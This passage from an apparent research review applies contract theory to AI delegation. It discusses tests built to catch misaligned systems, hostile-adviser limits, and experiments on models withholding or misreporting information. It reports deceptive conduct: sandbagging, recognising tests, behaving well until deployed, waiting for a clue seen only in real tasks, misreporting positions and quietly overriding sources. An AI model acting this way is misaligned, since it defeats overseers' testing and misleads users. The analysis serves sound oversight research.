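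A developer might also offer a system something in return for disclosing a hidden aim. This would be a kind of information rent, and it would work only if the system trusted the developer enough. Suppose that, by the system's own measure, silence is worth 10, while disclosure is worth 25 if the developer keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't. The system should disclose only if it thinks the developer is at least 40% likely to keep the promise. No court would enforce the promise, and the developer could use the disclosure to retrain the system. That would be a harsher version of the ratchet effect. Zhou and Ackerman studied effort, not disclosure, but their results give little reason to expect a promised outcome to be enough to get a system to disclose.

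### How models respond to contracts

Models respond to incentives much more predictably when they act for someone else in a game with clear payoffs. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye et al., 2026) has Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller does best to accept because nobody else wants the product. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product.

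An option contract can solve the problem. If the buyer must choose between buying at $15,000 and getting nothing, it will buy an adapted product but not an ordinary one, and the seller makes $7,000 by adapting. In theory, this protection disappears if the buyer can turn down the option and then make its own offer. The table compares the models with people who played almost the same game in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

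| Contract | Does theory predict that the seller adapts? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000 | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, but the buyer may make its own offer | No | 67.2% | 0% |

Hoppe and Schmitz thought that people treated the contract price as a standard of what each side deserved, even when the buyer could ignore it. The models showed no sign of this, and they didn't seem to be following a simple rule of thumb either. When Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that a simple rule favored adapting but adapting would leave the seller worse off, only one of 185 sellers adapted. A contract with sound incentives may therefore work better with such systems than with people, while one that relies on a sense of fairness may not work at all.

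The prompts told the models to maximize profit for their side, but removing that instruction barely changed the results. However, the game had no hidden knowledge, and each pair dealt only once. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studied longer contracts that the models negotiated themselves in ordinary language. The models did worse than a simple program that made gradual concessions, and they broke their contracts when convenient. A user who relies on a system's promise would therefore need some way to enforce it.

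Some models put another party's interests above their assigned payoff. In an experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model could keep a reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee to discover a hazard facing its partner. If it paid, the team succeeded and earned 1 in total, of which the model received a set share. With a fee of 0.10, the model gained by paying only if its share was above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol started paying very close to the break-even share at every fee. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 98% of the cases where paying would leave it worse off, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

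But in a fuller version of the game, where success also depended on the partner's actions, Fable 5 paid only 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. A principal that had written a contract based on the first experiment would have badly misjudged how the system behaved in this one.

### Limiting what a hostile adviser can do

A user can also limit the harm from a hostile system by controlling the information it receives, without paying it or knowing its objective (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025, *Friend or Foe*). Suppose 40% of a hospital's patients need a risky treatment. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each it doesn't treat. Without further information, the hospital treats nobody.

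The hospital also tells an AI system whether each patient has an attribute that 40% of patients have, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and an honest system reports this. The hospital then gains 0.4 per patient on average.

The hospital knows that 40% of patients need treatment and will reject any report that implies a different figure. A hostile system can still claim that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the other 60% do, which gives the expected 40%. The hospital then treats everyone without the attribute, none of whom actually need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

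The hospital can reduce this risk by choosing an attribute that fewer patients have. It treats a group only if the system reports that at least half of the group needs treatment. If just under 20% of patients have the attribute, the rest make up slightly more than 80%, and half of that is more than the known 40%. The system therefore can't get the larger group treated. It can influence treatment only for the smaller group, which is less than 20% of patients, so the hospital gains or loses at most 0.2 per patient.

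| Share of patients with the attribute | Best case, honest system | Worst case, hostile system | Average if 20% likely to be hostile | If 40% likely | If 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute given | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |

Fudenberg and Liang call these three choices distrust, hedging and trust. Here the hospital should trust the system if the chance that it is hostile is below one third, hedge if the chance is between one third and one half, and otherwise tell it nothing. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two thirds, hedging has no advantage. The hospital should then trust the system if it is more likely to be honest than hostile, and otherwise tell it nothing.

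The hospital can do better if it knows a limit on how much an attribute can reveal. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the system is equally likely to be honest or hostile. Without such a limit, the hospital can't expect to gain anything. But if it finds an attribute that 16% of patients have, and knows that at least 16% of any group the attribute picks out will need treatment, a hostile system can no longer fill the treated group entirely with patients who don't need treatment. The hospital then gains 0.163 per patient in the best case and loses 0.110 in the worst, for an average gain of 0.027.

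These bounds are useful because they hold whatever the system's objective. But the best case requires a helpful attribute as well as an honest system, and if the attribute is uninformative, even honest advice has no value. The model also leaves out partly aligned systems. And the hospital must know the true rate of need, which it may not know for a new disease or a rare kind of patient.

### Tests that could be the real thing

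The spending caps that rose with demonstrated ability relied on tests that a weak system couldn't pass, but a system with bad aims can pass a test of its aims by behaving well until the test ends. Bergemann and colleagues report that AI models have sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested.

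*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a principal who can make tests look exactly like the real task and erase the system's memory after each one. This is difficult with people but easy with software, since the principal can run many copies or restart a single copy. The system knows how many tests there will be but not whether the current task is one of them, so it has to use the same strategy each time, though that strategy can be random.

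Suppose 30% of systems are misaligned. The principal gains 1 if the system it deploys behaves well and loses 1 if it behaves badly. A misaligned system gains 1 by behaving badly in the real task and loses 1 by behaving well. If it can recognize the tests, it passes them all and then misbehaves, so the principal gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per system by deploying every system that passes.

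Now suppose there is one test that looks like deployment. A misaligned system that always behaves well is deployed but gains nothing it wants, and if it always behaves badly, it is never deployed. If it behaves well with probability *p*, it passes the test with probability *p* and then expects a payoff of (1 − *p*) − *p*, so its expected payoff before the test is *p*(1 − 2*p*). This is highest at *p* = 1/4, so it fails the test three times in four. With five tests, it behaves well 42% of the time in each but passes all five only 1.3% of the time. The principal's average payoff rises to 0.66 with one test and almost 0.70 with five, close to what it would earn if it knew every system's type.

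Chen and colleagues call this screening. If misaligned systems care enough about being deployed, the principal can do better by disciplining them. Suppose a misaligned system gains 3 instead of 1 by behaving badly. It is willing to behave well up to 75% of the time in order to be deployed. The principal can run many tests and deploy any system that behaves well in just under 75% of them. A misaligned system then also behaves well about 75% of the time in the real task, which gives the principal a payoff of 0.5. The principal's average payoff approaches 0.85.

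Unlike screening, discipline requires commitment. Once deploying a misaligned system is profitable, the principal will want to deploy it whatever the tests reveal, and a system that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the principal can therefore expect at most 0.7, the same as from perfect screening.

Screening can also work if the system picks up clues about whether it is in a test or the real task. A misaligned system must behave badly after at least some clues, or it would lose by being deployed. If every clue also turns up regularly in tests, enough tests will catch it. But if some clue appears only in the real task, perhaps an email from a real customer, the system can wait for that clue before behaving badly.

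If the principal can't erase the system's memory, it can choose the number of tests at random. When every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned system does best to misbehave on the first task, and the principal catches it 99 times in 100. The other time, the number drawn is 0 and the principal has to deploy the system untested. A principal that can't commit to deploying an untested system gains nothing from testing, because the system knows that the last task must be real.

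### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People often delegate to advisers who know more than they do, even when the advisers' interests differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it makes sense to delegate to an AI system whose aims and ability are both uncertain. That depends on the system's accuracy, its alignment and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

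It has been proved that a user should hand over every possible decision only if the system's values are almost identical to the user's and the user would adopt its judgments on learning them. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. A user who knows this will disagree with the forecaster about some bets on the weather. But a user with no other information never does worse by letting the forecaster choose, and sometimes does better.

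One of the paper's examples shows how misalignment can outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and makes 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain before he decides. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob is equally likely to value every result at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. This reduces her average to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

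In another example, Bob has the same information and values as Alice but greater reach. Alice can choose from three boxes, which bring her 0.67 on average when she opens only those worth opening. Bob can also choose from two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. She should delegate to him even if he keeps up to 1.23 for himself. (These figures are average payoffs, whereas Herrmann and colleagues use a score that gives extra weight to gains.) Greater reach can also be dangerous, because an AI system's additional options may include much worse ones.

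The user needs a reasonable estimate of how misaligned the system is to make this calculation, but the system doesn't have to be aligned. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the user and the system both maximize expected utility, and they concede that neural networks may not. They suggest that users could learn when to delegate by trial and error, though this becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since even one bad decision may be unacceptable.

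### How often models withhold and misreport

Experiments can measure dishonesty directly when the experimenter knows what a model knows. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulates a trading firm with two traders. In each of ten rounds, each trader receives a private signal about the market that is right 70% of the time and decides whether to share it with the other. Both then trade and report their positions to a manager, who can't see their actual positions. A trader withholds if it keeps back a signal that would have helped the firm, and misreports if it states a false position.

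In one version, a fixed rule sets the traders' budgets based on what they actually did, so lying gains them nothing. In the other, the manager divides the money based on their reports, so lying might benefit them. Each version produced 1,200 decisions.

| Version | Withheld | Misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Lying can't pay | 63 (5%) | 23 (2%) |
| Lying might pay | 47 (4%) | 4 (0.3%) |

Incentive theory predicts more false reports when lying might pay, but traders made only four in that version of the experiment, compared with 23 in the other. This is weak evidence that models ignore such incentives, because the experiment did not establish that lying paid. Only three of the four false reports came before a division of the money, and the traders who made those three lost slightly on average. Some of the 23 may have been mistakes, since the traders had nothing to gain from them.

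All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in December 2024, almost two years before the study. Newer models may behave quite differently, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the payoffs closely in Yao and colleagues' game.

The traders also wrote private notes before each decision, which made withholding somewhat easier to detect. In the version where lying might benefit a trader, a monitor that could inspect only 5% of decisions would have caught 38% of the costly cases with the notes and 29% without them. But the notes didn't predict what a trader would do a round later. The manager's messages were also a poor guide to its actions. It divided the money less equally when the firm's founder tied capital to performance, yet only 0.3% of its messages contained an explicit threat to cut a trader's funds.

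Even without competition between agents, models can fail to pass on information. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how faithfully models handled sources that confirmed or opposed a claim. Llama 3.1 70B was faithful to 95.7% of the confirming sources but only 69.6% of the opposing ones. When it reasoned step by step, its faithfulness to opposing sources fell to 54.3%. The smaller 8B version, when it answered directly, had a gap of only 7 points between confirming and opposing sources. The paper's explanation is that alignment training leads models to override their sources without telling the user. If so, a summary of 300 files could be least reliable where the files are most surprising.

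Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would displease the person asking. Given a choice between such a question and an otherwise similar one, a model would choose the unwelcome one only about one time in seven. A user who lets a system decide what to report on may therefore hear less bad news, even if everything the system reports is true.

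### When the user can't follow the system's reasoning

Every contract discussed so far has used terms that both sides understand, such as units, dollars and test scores. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people and AI systems may not share such terms. Under asymmetric information, one side knows more facts, but both describe the world in the same way. Under what Brunnermeier calls *asymmetric understanding*, an AI system acts on concepts that people can't translate into their own, so they can't fully specify what they want it to do or check from the outside whether it is doing it.

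A menu written in human terms could miss the distinctions that a more knowledgeable AI system uses to choose. Suppose a firm offers its purchasing system either a high spending limit with a short list of approved suppliers or a low limit with a free choice of supplier. The firm expects a system that shares its aims to choose the short list. But the system may sort suppliers by a pattern that nobody at the firm has noticed, and choose whichever option suits that pattern. The firm would then be wrong to treat the choice as evidence of whether the system shares its aims.

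The set of possible actions raises a similar difficulty. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the principal has a complete list of possible actions, but a real principal can't forbid an action it has never imagined. Tian separates what a system can do from what its principal permits, and in practice the two can be hard to match. A firm that allows a system to send emails may not foresee everything the system can do with them. Giving the agent a share of the output, as Carroll proposes, protects a principal against unknown actions, but only if the agent cares about its share.

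Brunnermeier's objection is a bigger problem for contracts that try to learn an agent's type than for those that only limit the harm the agent can do. The hospital's protection depends on how many patients the system can influence, and the hospital doesn't need to understand the system's reasoning. The tests in Chen and colleagues' model require the principal to recognize bad behavior, but not to know the motive. Brunnermeier recommends similar safeguards: strict and simple rules, genuine randomization, and separate markets where people can still trade if the AI systems fail.

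Brunnermeier calls these proposals speculative, presents asymmetric understanding as a scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. Language models also learn from human writing, which should give them at least some concepts in common with their users. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out correct answers from a model's internal states, which shows that researchers can already interpret some of what a model encodes. But they needed known answers to train it, which users who delegate to a system because it knows more usually don't have.
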